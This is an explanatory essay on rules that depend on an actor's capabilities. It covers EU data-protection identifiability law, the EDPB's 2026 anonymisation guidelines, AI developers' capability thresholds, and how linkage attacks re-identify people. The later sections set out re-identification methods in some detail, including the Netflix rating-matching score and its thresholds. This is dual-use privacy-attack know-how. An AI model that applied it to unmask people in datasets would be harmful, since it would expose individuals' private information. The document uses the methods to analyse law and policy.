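# Safety rules defined by an actor's capabilities, and how AI changes what they cover

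## What it means for a rule to depend on ability

Some legal and safety rules apply only if somebody could do a certain thing with reasonable effort, such as identifying people in a dataset or breaking into a defended computer. The wording of such a rule can stay the same for years while the task becomes easier, and artificial intelligence (AI) is making several of these tasks easier.

When a hospital gives an independent research institute excerpts from patient records that name no one, EU data protection law covers the institute's copy only if the institute could identify the patients by means it is reasonably likely to use. If identifying them would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, the records are anonymous in the institute's hands and the law does not apply to them there, even if the hospital can still identify every patient. This example comes from *Guidelines 02/2026 on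 Anonymisation*, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, adopted in July 2026 and put out for public comment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy, sets a similar test for biological and chemical threats. A model counts as "High" in this area if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has safeguards against misuse in place. Such policies are called safety frameworks, and a level of ability that triggers required safeguards is called a capability threshold.

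In the same document, one way for a model to reach the High level for cybersecurity is to automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", roughly computers whose owners have taken reasonable steps to defend them. What counts as reasonable changes from year to year, and the phrase doesn't specify which year's standard applies.

### The four parts

Whether a capability-relative rule applies depends on what some actor can do with a given amount of effort. Such a rule has four parts: the relevant actor, meaning the person or organisation whose abilities count; the act; a limit on effort, beyond which the act counts as out of reach; and a baseline or date of assessment, which determines what tools the actor has.

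| Part | EU data protection | OpenAI's High level, biology and chemistry | OpenAI's High level, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant actor | Anyone the data may reach, thieves included | A novice with a basic technical background | Not stated |
| Act | Telling one person in the data apart from the others | Making a known biological or chemical threat | Automated attacks, or automated discovery and use of software flaws |
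| Limit on effort | Disproportionate time, cost and labour | No figure; the model's help must be "meaningful" | No figure; some targets must be "reasonably hardened" |
| Baseline or date | Technology at the time of processing, plus foreseeable developments | Tools available in 2021 | "Existing" bottlenecks, undated |

The gaps in the right-hand column are typical. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes industry thresholds because they often don't specify whether the person using the model against a hardened target is a novice or an expert. A developer who tests only with novices in mind may underestimate what an expert could do with the same model.

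In data protection law, almost anybody can turn out to be the relevant actor. The EDPB's list includes rogue employees, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, and which of them count depends on where the data could end up. An actor's means also include what it can get others to do. In one of the EDPB's examples, a business partner could not run a technique itself but could easily hire someone who can, so the technique is among the partner's means. By that reasoning, an AI system that anyone can rent adds to the abilities of everyone who might rent it.

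Re-identification is finding out whom a record is about after someone has removed the names and other direct identifiers. A baseline is the set of tools and knowledge that an assessor assumes an actor has without the model under assessment. Uplift is how much that model increases the actor's ability to cause harm over the baseline. OpenAI's 2021 date sets a pre-AI baseline, meaning one without modern AI systems. A post-AI baseline includes the models people can already get.

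### The effort test

Under the limit on effort, an act counts as feasible at time t if the resources it would take the relevant actor at that time, c(t), are less than the most that actor would reasonably spend, B. The resources counted are money, hours and any expertise the actor has to hire.

The rule's drafter chooses the actor and the act, and sets B loosely with a word like "reasonable" or "disproportionate". The drafter does not set c(t), which is a fact about the world. When c(t) falls, the result can change without any change in the law.

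Suppose that a specialist charging €50 an hour needs forty hours to find out whom a record is about, and that the recipient would reasonably spend up to €500 on this. Identification would cost €2,000, so the person is not identifiable. If software then cuts the work to two hours, the cost falls to €100, and the same record becomes personal data for the same recipient. The legal change happens abruptly at the €500 threshold. A fall from €2,000 to €600 would have no legal effect, but a further fall to €490 would make the record personal data, and the recipient might well notice neither fall.

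Real tests are more complicated. Under the EDPB's guidance, assessors also exclude means that are impossible, which amounts to an infinite cost, or that a legal prohibition actually restrains the actor from using. B can vary too, because the EDPB wants assessors to consider what the re-identified data would be worth to the actor, to the extent that this value offsets the effort. The cost c(t) can also rise, for example when owners patch their software or an organisation takes down a public file that an attacker would have needed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds by how much a model adds to an actor's power to do severe harm, relative to existing tools. It expects the choice of thresholds to keep changing, partly because society is adapting to AI.

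Thresholds for uplift need two costs, the actor's cost with baseline tools and the same actor's cost with the model. OpenAI nearly states this in its "net new" criterion, one of five that a danger must meet before the company tracks it closely. The harm must be one that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not cause at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that actor. In the notation above, the actor's cost is above B without the model and below B with it.

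### Three effects of rising ability

The effect of a fall in c(t) depends on where the comparison appears in the rule. The rule can go wrong, or at least work differently from what its drafters had in mind, in three ways, and discussions of "AI outpacing regulation" tend to treat them as one problem.

EU data protection law exempts anonymous data, meaning data that nobody relevant can feasibly re-identify, so the exemption shrinks as re-identification gets easier and cheaper. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says the likelihood of re-identification typically grows over time, and that once it is no longer insignificant, data that used to be anonymous should count as personal again. Whoever decides how and why to use the data is then accountable for it, even if they have done nothing new. The EDPB also judges that most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary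 hardware with limited resources. It says AI, especially AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), will probably cut the time and cost further, though it doesn't estimate by how much.

A test that compares each model with a moving baseline can fail to trigger even as small increases in risk add up. Developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, but they do not agree on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released. If each new model makes some harmful act 10% cheaper than the previous model did, a policy that requires safeguards only when a model halves the cost relative to its predecessor will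 never trigger, even though after seven models the act costs less than half of what it did at the start (0.9⁷ is about 0.48).

Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, crediting the worry to Alaga and Chen (2025), and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing models with earlier AI can lead to "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks". The problem follows from the structure of the comparison, whether or not any developer has yet let risk build up this way. Comparing a product with its predecessors can be reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues point out that European transport regulation requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. That baseline tightens over time because trains mostly get safer, but the baseline for AI models loosens if each generation can do more harm than the last.

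Keeping the baseline fixed solves this problem but causes the remaining effect, in which every new model crosses the threshold and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. In the invented example, a policy that always compared with the starting cost would cover the seventh model and every model after it.

Some of OpenAI's ratings already fail to distinguish between models with different abilities. In September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and later that month added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the release's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). All three are rated High in biology and chemistry. Sol and Luna are also both rated High in cybersecurity, and their predecessors had the same ratings in both fields. Yet on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks,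 Sol scored 81.7% and Luna 43.4%. OpenAI has also retired two of its tests for High cyber ability because they had become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

The ratings no longer show that Sol is much the better attacker of the two. The High rating still brings safeguards, though, and a developer could fairly argue that a minimum threshold is meant to cover everything above it.

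A higher capability level restores the distinction between models for a while, and OpenAI has one, called Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. By Astra's release in September, OpenAI had classified it as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical level therefore separates Astra from Sol and Luna, but only for as long as other models stay below it. OpenAI evidently expects to need more than its present levels, since it committed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework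 to better reflect what future models can do.

These effects change what rules cover in opposite directions. As re-identification gets easier, the law covers more data, but easier attacks can leave a policy with a moving baseline covering less than its drafters intended. Calling a rule out of date therefore explains little unless one knows which comparison has shifted.

### Why lawmakers write such rules anyway

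The simplest reason to base a rule on ability is that ability tracks risk, though imperfectly, more closely than most things a regulator could measure. The same table of diagnoses is far more dangerous on a public website than in a locked research institute, and a rule based on who could do what with it treats the two differently. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' capability thresholds stand in for risk but don't measure how likely or severe the harm would be, and that they often neglect outside circumstances, such as who is trying to attack.

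Drafters of a rule that depends on ability also don't have to list the techniques it covers. The EDPB interprets "means" broadly, to include reading a document, searching the web and running extremely complex analyses, and it mentions special-purpose AI agents among the techniques an assessor should consider. The test therefore covers these agents now, even if nobody foresaw them when the EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016.

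A rule that depends on ability also avoids restrictions that a blunter rule would impose for no benefit. Because anonymous data falls outside the regulation, researchers and companies can use it far more freely. The EDPB offers organisations a simplified assessment that ignores differences in ability between the people who might attempt re-identification, and it accepts that anyone using this assessment may end up treating anonymous data as personal. AI developers reason similarly about their models. In a safety framework that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, one developer defends judging a model by the harm it would enable, so as to limit catastrophic risk "without unduly hindering innovation of models that do not pose catastrophic risks". The developer has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it could still be right.

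The drawback of a rule that depends on ability is that someone has to assess each actor's abilities. The EDPB concedes that this can be quite complex, and that an assessor may wrongly declare data anonymous because they do not know what another party can do. AI makes that mistake easier to make, since an assessor's knowledge of what outsiders can do becomes outdated sooner.

Rules based on a list or a quantity don't require anyone to assess ability. For example, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Anyone with the training records can check that number once, and it stays the same whatever people turn out to be able to do with the model.

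## When data counts as identifiable in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody can identify them directly or indirectly, by a name or number or by facts about their body, finances or social life. The article does not mention the effort involved, which is covered in Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph in the regulation's preamble that courts use to interpret the articles. Under the recital, an assessor considers all the means of identification that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use. To judge which means are reasonably likely, the assessor considers objective factors such as the cost and time of identification, given the technology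 available at the time of the processing and "technological developments".

Lawmakers added cost, time and technology to the test for identifiability in 2016, when they adopted the GDPR. The 1995 directive it replaced had a recital that referred only to means "likely reasonably to be used". Anyone applying the current text has to expect that whether data counts as identifiable will change over time.

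An assessor has to settle two things before considering how much effort it would take to identify someone. First, the information must relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. For example, according to the EDPB, location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks. Second, the assessor checks whether the holder has already identified the person. If so, the data is not anonymous, however hard the identification was. If not, the assessor decides which actors' means count, works out what those actors could do, and excludes whatever they are not reasonably likely to do. A person can be identified without a name if they can be told apart from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, as advertisers do when they track a device across websites without knowing who owns it.

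### What rules a means out

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification is practically impossible because it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. In either case, the risk of identification "appears in reality to be insignificant". The EDPB now treats impossibility, disproportionate effort and legal prohibition as three separate limits.

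Cheaper technology mainly weakens the effort limit. It can't help an attacker who needs information that nobody recorded. It doesn't change legal prohibitions either, although it may make them easier to break. The EDPB presumes that people follow the law, but evidence can rebut this, for example if nobody enforces the prohibition, if the gains from breaking it outweigh the costs and risks, or if people have broken it before in comparable situations.

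In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to give a public authority data that nobody can re-identify without privileged information stored on the company's servers. The data is anonymous for the authority, because the authority obeys the law and won't break into the servers. But criminals abroad might intercept the data, and they could probably steal the privileged information too, because the company's network security is becoming outdated. The data is therefore not anonymous for them, and the company decides to upgrade its security before testing again. The legal status of a dataset can thus depend on how hard it is to hack a server, and hacking is another task that AI is making easier.

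The EDPB gives a contract that forbids re-identification less weight than a prohibition by law, even when the contract binds the parties, because they can change or ignore it. Contract terms may support technical protections but not replace them.

### Whose abilities count

Neither Article 4(1) nor Recital 26 specifies whose ability to identify a person counts, beyond "the controller or another person", and the Court has decided this case by case.

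Patrick Breyer sued the German state to stop federal websites from storing their visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which change with each new connection. A website operator cannot tell from such an address who the visitor was, but the visitor's internet provider can. Germany's Federal Court of Justice described two views of such cases. Under the "objective" view, the address is personal data for everyone as long as anyone can identify the visitor. Under the "relative" view, it is personal data for the internet provider but not for a website operator who would need disproportionate effort to find out the visitor's name.

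In *Breyer* the Court of Justice asked what the website operator itself could do, which is closer to the relative view, but it counted even indirect help from others. German law did not let the internet provider give the name directly to the operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and start a prosecution. That was enough to make the addresses personal data for the operator, whether or not it ever used this route, provided the German court confirmed that the route existed.

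The next case widened the class of actors. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about alleged fraud by an unnamed Greek scientist. It mentioned her sex, nationality and youth, a grant of about €1.1 million, the agency that awarded it, and a father who worked at the same university. A German journalist identified her and named her on Twitter. She sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed her claim, partly because an average reader could not have identified her from the press release alone. The General Court considered the journalist a specialist investigator with outside knowledge.

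The Court of Justice of the EU reversed this in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*, usually called *OC v Commission*. Indirect identification always involves outside information, and the law puts no conditions on who may hold it. A press release is meant for journalists, so the lower court had no reason to treat them differently from the average reader. Colleagues in the scientist's field could recognise her without much effort. Strangers could identify her by browsing the roughly 70 projects hosted in Greece on the funding agency's website and running a few more searches. The Court did not consider that effort "in any way disproportionate", especially since a story about fraud makes people want to investigate. The scientist did not have to prove that any colleague had identified her. When the case went back, the General Court awarded her compensation, according to eucrim's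 *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*.

The Court was judging a search by a person at a keyboard. If the list had contained 7,000 projects instead of 70, a journalist in 2020 might well have given up, and the case could have gone the other way. The length of the list matters much less when software can read each page and compare the details.

### The SRB judgment

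Both of those rulings brought more data within the law. The Court of Justice of the EU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (4 September 2025) confirmed that data can also fall outside the law, depending on which actor is relevant.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it put Spain's Banco Popular into resolution, and later it invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. Participants registered with proof of identity and then submitted comments through an online form, which gave every comment a random 33-digit code. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with the codes but without names. Only the SRB had the database that linked the codes to people.

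Data in this form is pseudonymised, meaning somebody has separated it from the information that would identify people, but that information still exists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints that the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and agreed with them. The SRB replied that it had sent Deloitte no personal data, because Deloitte could not tell who had written what. In 2023 the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

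On appeal, the Court of Justice rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal data because the identifying information exists somewhere. Pseudonymisation can put data outside data protection law for a recipient such as Deloitte if the recipient can't undo the protections while it controls the processing. The protections must also really prevent it from attributing the comments to people by other means, including cross-checking with other information. The Court also gave a practical reason: the law requires controllers to inform the people in their data, and an organisation can't do that if it has no way of identifying them.

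Yet the EDPS won the appeal. When a controller collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. The Court held that, for this duty, identifiability depends on the controller's position at the time of collection. The SRB could identify every commenter, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to deal with the SRB's remaining argument. It did not decide whether Deloitte could have identified the commenters, although the EDPS had argued that nothing prevented it.

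The relevant actor thus depends on the legal duty at issue and on who holds the data. It can also be a later holder. If the recipient passes the data on, and the Court cannot rule out that the next holder has reasonable means of identifying people, the data is personal for that transfer and for what the next holder does with it. The EDPB reads the case law as making the data indirectly personal for the sender too, if such a transfer is reasonably likely. A company with no interest in AI could therefore acquire legal duties because a likely customer for its data has gained better tools.

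The law makes one important exception to judging each party by its own abilities. If an agency analyses customer records on a shop's behalf, the shop's abilities count for both, since otherwise the shop could escape the law by outsourcing the work.

### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The EDPB wrote its *Guidelines 02/2026* partly to absorb these judgments and partly to replace advice from 2014, which it considered overtaken by developments in AI and other technology. The draft sets out the objective factors that decide whether an actor is reasonably likely to use a means:

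- how aggregated, precise and distinctive the data is
- the setting in which the holder releases or uses it, including lasting restrictions on access
- what additional information would identify people, and how easily the actor could obtain it
- the cost and time of obtaining that information
- the technology available at the time of processing, "as well as reasonably foreseeable technological developments"

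The last factor requires an assessor to forecast. The list doesn't specify how many years ahead to look, and for AI that choice could easily determine whether the data counts as identifiable. Somebody who publishes a dataset can't take it back if the forecast turns out wrong.

The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would want to identify the people in a dataset. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification sometimes happens by accident. So although the public's curiosity helped to show in *OC* that identification was likely, an assessor should be wary of citing a lack of curiosity to show that it is unlikely.

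An actor's means include those of other people, as with the business partner who can hire somebody to run a technique. The EDPB calls this a chain of means and asks how likely the whole chain is to occur. A chain that needs a data broker, a statistician and a careless employee is less likely than one that needs only one of them. AI could change this calculation by shortening the chain, if one agent can do work that used to need several people.

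The guidelines offer two ways to assess whether data is anonymous. Under the contextual approach, the assessor examines each relevant party's abilities separately. This follows the legal standard closely but risks a false positive, the EDPB's term for wrongly declaring data anonymous. The simplified approach ignores differences in ability and assumes that if a means exists, somebody will be able to use it. It risks a false negative, which is wrongly treating anonymous data as personal. An organisation may choose this more cautious approach for itself, but nobody else can use it to prove that the organisation's data is personal.

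An assessor can also combine the two approaches. In another example, a controller finds under the simplified approach that somebody could re-identify its records with certain additional medical information. It then uses the contextual approach to check whether any relevant party could get that information. The simplified approach works better when outsiders' abilities are changing quickly, since the assessor doesn't need to know who has acquired which tool. Its result still depends on the date of the assessment, because new techniques keep appearing.

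### The three criteria

Both approaches use the same three technical criteria. Data that meets all of them is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the assessor has to investigate further.

No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. In the EDPB's example of uniqueness, many people on a street wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. Records that contain more values are more likely to be unique.

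The No Linkage criterion concerns matching a record to other information about the same person. Data is likely to meet it if the same information isn't recorded elsewhere and doesn't correlate with anything that is. Answers to an opinion survey may qualify, as long as they come without demographic details.

No Inference requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could also affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. Totals can fail this test even though they contain no individual records. Suppose a company publishes its spending on engineers' salaries, €550,000, and an internal report shows that five of its six engineers work in a team that costs €480,000. Anyone who sees both figures can work out that the sixth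 engineer earns €70,000.

It can be difficult to tell whether a conclusion depends on a particular person's data, especially when an opaque automated system produced it. For such cases, the EDPB describes comparing the released anonymised data with a version produced the same way but without that person's records. If an analyst can infer a fact about the person equally well from both versions, the inference comes from what similar people have in common. If the inference works only with the version that includes the person's records, it relies on those records, and the released data relates to that person. For example, a bank might learn from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default, and then turn down a new applicant. The bank has inferred something about the applicant, but this doesn't make the old records personal data about the applicant.

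In one running example of how the criteria and the choice of actor fit together, a research institute holds a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Anyone who knew those three details about a patient, and knew that the patient was in the table, could link the diagnosis to them. The institute assumes that the table may leak despite good security, so it counts hackers, accidental recipients and anyone who gets the table from them among the relevant actors. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives because it thinks they are extremely unlikely to come across a leaked copy. The institute argues that the table is anonymous because none of the remaining actors would know who is in it. This argument looks fragile if patients discuss their treatment in public posts, since a hacker with a search agent could then learn what the institute expects only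 friends and family to know.

The EDPB raises a similar concern in its remarks on AI. The documented techniques already take little effort to run, so the effort needed to identify people now protects them mainly where the additional information is scattered or hard to find. Besides making the techniques even easier to run, AI may cut the time needed to gather and combine information from many sources, at least public ones. That could lead to "significant increases in the means reasonably likely to be used". Experiments are needed to measure the increase, but if the EDPB is right, the legal status of many datasets will depend less on the attacker's skill and more on whether the matching information is public.

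### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, two months after the SRB judgment, the European Commission proposed changing Article 4(1) as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said it wanted the definition to take account of the Court's case law on pseudonymised data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if another organisation had such means. The information also would not become personal data for the first organisation merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person.

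The part of the Commission's version about later recipients arguably went beyond the case law. The Court had said that data can indirectly become personal for a controller who makes it available to people able to identify the data subjects. The Commission's version would have let an organisation consider mainly its own ability to identify them.

Supporters saw a useful limit on a law that had come to cover too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, lists the "entity-relative personal-data test" among the Commission's four main GDPR reforms and criticizes regulators for turning the regulation into a "law of everything". Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction when the Council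 of the EU, which represents the member states, backed away from simplifying the GDPR.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), they supported simplification in general but had significant reservations about the new definition and regretted that the Commission had not made a full impact assessment. The EDPB had raised a similar concern during the SRB case, warning that a recipient-based reading could let organisations share, publish and export pseudonymised data without restriction. The judgment weakened that concern by keeping onward transfers within the law, but the Commission's sentence about later recipients would have revived it. Civil society groups also opposed the change. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed the Council's decision to drop both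 the change and a plan to give the Commission wide powers to redefine pseudonymised data.

A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 had already removed the new definition. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, France welcomed keeping the definition as the Court interprets it, while Poland welcomed the deletion but remained open to addressing the issue another way. The Council announced its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation. White also quotes the head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the Commission's change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

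The European Parliament had not agreed its position by then, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the draft as largely preserving safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. In mid-November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR amendments as planned.

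The dispute is about whose abilities count. Under both the existing law and the Commission's definition, whether data is identifiable depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, so AI would change what either version covers. An organisation that looked only at its own abilities would still have to include the AI tools it could rent, but under the Commission's wording it could pay less attention to what later recipients might do with theirs.

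### British and American tests

The UK kept the GDPR's definition after leaving the EU, but its data protection regulator recommends applying it with a "motivated intruder" test. An organisation applying the test imagines someone who wants to identify a person in the data but has no prior knowledge of them. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The basic version of the test assumes that the intruder has no hacking skills or specialist equipment and does not commit burglary.

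In the United States, rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let a hospital or insurer free data from restrictions by removing a fixed list of identifiers or by having an expert assess the risk of identification. The expert must have experience with accepted statistical and scientific methods for making data unidentifiable, and must conclude that the risk is "very small" and document the reasons. The rules don't give a number for "very small".

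| Test | Relevant actor | What the actor can use |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, contextual approach | Each party the data may reach, thieves included | Its own means and any help it is reasonably likely to get |
| GDPR, simplified approach | Anyone, regardless of differences in ability | Any means that exists |
| UK motivated intruder | A competent, determined person with no prior knowledge | Public sources and ordinary enquiries |
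| HIPAA expert determination | The anticipated recipient | The data and other reasonably available information |

The British test assumes a motive, so it avoids the argument about motivation that troubles the EDPB. An organisation can also run the test in practice by asking a person to play the intruder. Its weak point is the line between ordinary competence and specialist skill. An intruder with a chatbot may be able to run a matching technique that used to require a statistician, and it isn't obvious whether the test should treat that as using the internet or as having specialist knowledge. Counting it as internet use seems more faithful to the test's purpose, because what the intruder can achieve matters more than where the skill comes from. On that reading, though, the intruder of 2026 is far more capable than one of ten years earlier, so an old test result is weak evidence of current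 risk.

Under HIPAA, the relevant actor is the person expected to receive the data. This is narrower than the EDPB's list of thieves, journalists and foreign spies. The expert only judges the risk that the recipient could identify someone, so a skilled statistician may properly find that risk very small because the recipient lacks the same skills. That reasoning gets harder to defend when the recipient can rent software that can do the statistician's work, even if the data and the other available information have not changed.

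## How linkage attacks work on structured data

A linkage attack re-identifies a record by matching it to another source about the same person. The classic attacks used structured data, meaning tables where each row describes one person and each column holds one kind of fact. If two tables share some columns and only one includes names, an attacker can match the rows and add the names to the other table.

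In the 1990s, the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission gave researchers hospital data on state employees without their names. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, ZIP code (the American postcode), sex and date of birth, and the hospital data included all of these except the name. *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) quotes and then disputes the usual account, in which only six people in Cambridge shared Governor William Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney found his hospital record and sent it to his office.

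### Why three facts are often enough

Each of the three facts is common, but few people share all three. With 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 80 possible years of birth, there are 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. If people were spread evenly over these, each neighbour would have a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing a given person's combination. In an area with n residents, the chance that nobody else shares it is (1 − 1/58,400)ⁿ⁻¹, which is about 87% for 8,000 residents and 63% for 27,000.

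Sweeney calculated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans, or 216 million people, probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found that only 61% did in the 1990 data and 63% in the 2000 census. Golle couldn't explain the difference without more detail about Sweeney's method.

Much of the gap probably comes from how Sweeney counted. She divided the residents of each ZIP code into age groups and counted everyone in a group as unique if the group had no more people than there are possible combinations of sex and birth date. A ten-year age group has 7,300 combinations. If it had 7,300 people, her rule would count them all as unique, but with random birthdays only about 37% would be. Her rule also counts nobody as unique in groups above the limit, which is an error in the opposite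 direction, but that affects only the remaining 13% of the population. Golle's lower figure is the better estimate because it uses the number of people of each sex and age in each ZIP code and assumes that births fall evenly over the year, which allows for people sharing a birth date by chance.

Most Americans were unique on three facts that many organisations collected routinely, one of which was the full birth date. The result depended heavily on the precision of that date. When Golle replaced the full date with the month and year, the share of people who were unique fell from 63% to 4.2%, and with the year alone it was 0.2%.

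### From unique to identified

To put a name to a unique record, the attacker needs a named source that includes the person, and some reason to think that nobody missing from that source fits the record equally well. Barth-Jones points out that the Cambridge voter list had 54,805 names in a city of roughly 99,000 people. Weld's ZIP code had about 174 men of his age, so the chance that none of the others shared his birthday was only about 62%.

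Sweeney still had the right record. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony, and newspapers had reported his hospital, tests and diagnosis. Barth-Jones argues that anyone could have recognised the record from the news without a voter list, and that an ordinary patient would have been much harder to find. This criticism of the example is fair, but it also means the attacker had more outside information than the usual story suggests.

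*Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) calculates the chance that a person is unique separately from the chance that a match is correct. If the probability that a random person has a given set of attributes is p, the chance that nobody else in a population of n has it is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. An attacker can still guess correctly when other people share the attributes. With two such lookalikes, the chance is one in three. After averaging over the possible numbers of lookalikes, the paper estimates that Weld had a 58% chance of being unique and that Sweeney's match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the hospital data had also shown that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

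Researchers fitted a statistical model to a 5% census sample and estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. They didn't put names to those people. The model is more useful to an attacker for judging which matches to trust. When the researchers trained it on 1% samples of US data, only about 5% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique turned out not to be. This undermined a common defence of partial datasets, that any match might really belong to somebody outside the sample.

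Sweeney's team later tried to name volunteers whose profiles the Personal Genome Project had published. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier on Security, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles the team reviewed gave a ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team used voter lists and other public records to name 241 of those 579 people, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames as correct. Sweeney's own group gives a range of 84–97% on the Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* page. The 42% success rate is close to the 45% one would expect if 63% of people have a unique combination of these details and roughly 71% of adults are registered to vote (0.63 × 0.71 ≈ 0.45).

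### Matching film ratings

Demographic matching needs the same few columns in both tables, preferably without errors. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an attack that works with whatever the attacker knows and tolerates mistakes. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested it on a dataset that Netflix, then a DVD rental service, had published in 2006 for a contest to improve its film recommendations. The dataset contained about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with no names. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the company had released only a sample and had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov checked two acquaintances' records and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other.

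The attacker starts with a few films that the target has seen, along with rough ratings and perhaps rough dates. A program scores each subscriber's record by comparing it with this information. A film adds more to the score if its rating and date in the record are close to what the attacker knows. Films that fewer people have rated also count for more, because each film is weighted by 1/log(s), where s is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

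The target may not be in the sample, so a high score isn't enough to establish a match. The program divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. To test this safeguard, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the attack again, and the program usually reported no match.

| What the attacker knows | Share of subscribers singled out |
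|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of which may be wrong, with dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, two of which may be wrong, with no dates | 84% |

The attack works because most people's records resemble nobody else's. For most subscribers in the Netflix dataset, no other subscriber had even a moderately similar list of films. Publishing more records adds little protection. If one wrong record in ten fit any single fact by chance, then on average only about 0.5 wrong records out of 480,189 would fit six facts. With ten times as many records, the attacker would have needed only one more fact. Narayanan and Shmatikov prove a general version of this result, in which the number of facts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

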